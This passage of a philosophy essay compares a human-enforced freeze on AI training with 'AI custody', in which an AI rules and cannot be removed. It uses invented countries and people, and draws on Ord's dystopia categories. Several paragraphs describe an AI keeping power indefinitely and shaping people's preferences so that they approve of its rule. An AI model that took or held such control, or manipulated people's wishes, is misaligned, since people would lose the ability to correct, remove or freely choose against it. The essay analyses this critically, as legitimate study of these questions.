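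Suppose a human freeze had a 5 percent chance of ending each year and AI custody had a 0.1 percent chance. Over 50 years, the freeze would have about a 92 percent chance of ending, and AI custody about a 5 percent chance. These figures are invented, but a real difference anywhere near this large would matter a great deal to Mara's children.

Human rule can be very hard to end too. The sixteenth-century writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that because people sustain a despot by obeying him and paying his taxes, they must be able to bring him down by stopping. Pettit calls this a fallacy. Each person would need to expect the others to stop as well, and they may have no shared plan. Aldova and Beresk could use automated surveillance to prevent people from ever forming one. A great-power freeze might last for centuries, especially if the two governments stayed on good terms and machines did most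 of the enforcement.

AI custody might also be temporary. The AI's builders might have designed it to rule for 50 years and then hand power back, which would make custody much less terrible. But if nobody could force it to step down, people's freedom would still depend on its decision. A majority vote to put the AI in charge with no way to remove it wouldn't help much, because those voters would have denied everyone after them the same choice.

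The prospect of reversal also matters more to some dissenters than to others. Nela has one year to live, so a ten-year freeze is as final for her as AI custody would be. Under the accountable freeze, she could ask a court to order an exemption for medical research, which matters more to her than a vote in ten years.

### A freeze that most people want

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an unrecoverable dystopia as a future in which civilization survives but is permanently stuck in a terrible state with almost no value. According to the EA Forum, he distinguishes three kinds by how many of the people living in them want them. Most people want a desired dystopia, only some want an enforced dystopia, and nobody wants an undesired dystopia.

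A ten-year limit on training AI wouldn't be a dystopia, because it would end and would leave most of what people value untouched. Permanently giving up technological development in general could more plausibly be one, because poverty and disease that later inventions might have ended would continue.

Suppose the three-country world adopted permanent relinquishment, with the same supporters as the freeze. With 46 percent in favor, it would be an enforced dystopia in Ord's terms, if it were a dystopia at all. If 5 million Aldovans then changed their minds, 51 percent would want it and it would become a desired dystopia, though nothing would have changed for Mara. A terrible and permanent freeze that most people want counts as a desired dystopia even though its supporters force it on everyone else. Ord's categories help explain how a dystopia might come about and survive, but they aren't a test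 of whether its rulers have a right to rule.

A freeze might also continue after it lost popular support. In a thought experiment by the writer Scott Alexander, described on the EA Forum, everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who breaks the rules. They all hate the system, but nobody dares to be the first to stop. A permanent treaty that required its members to punish any country that stopped enforcing it could similarly persist even if they all hated it. An expiry date would let such a treaty end without anyone having to break it.

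AI custody could be any of these kinds, but a desired dystopia might last longest, because the AI could shape what people wanted. Their approval would then be weak evidence that the AI's rule was legitimate, for the reason Simmons gives about states that indoctrinate their subjects. Human rulers who controlled every school for several generations could produce the same approval, though probably less reliably.

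Whether a future counts as a dystopia also depends on one's moral theory. According to the EA Forum, classical utilitarians might call a world a dystopia even if everyone in it permanently lived as well as the most privileged people in today's rich countries, because much more happiness would have been possible. By that standard, a broad, permanent freeze could be a dystopia even if it was fair and popular, and an AI that kept making people happier might rule better than the humans who had stopped progress.

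Most other moral views also give people reasons to keep changing their societies. In *The Long Reflection*, Ord (2020) thinks humans have left many of their harshest injustices behind but still have a long way to go, citing the billions of animals in the modern meat industry. Under a narrow human freeze, people could keep arguing about how to treat animals and change their laws if they changed their minds. In AI custody, they might have the same arguments but could act on their conclusions only if the AI let them.
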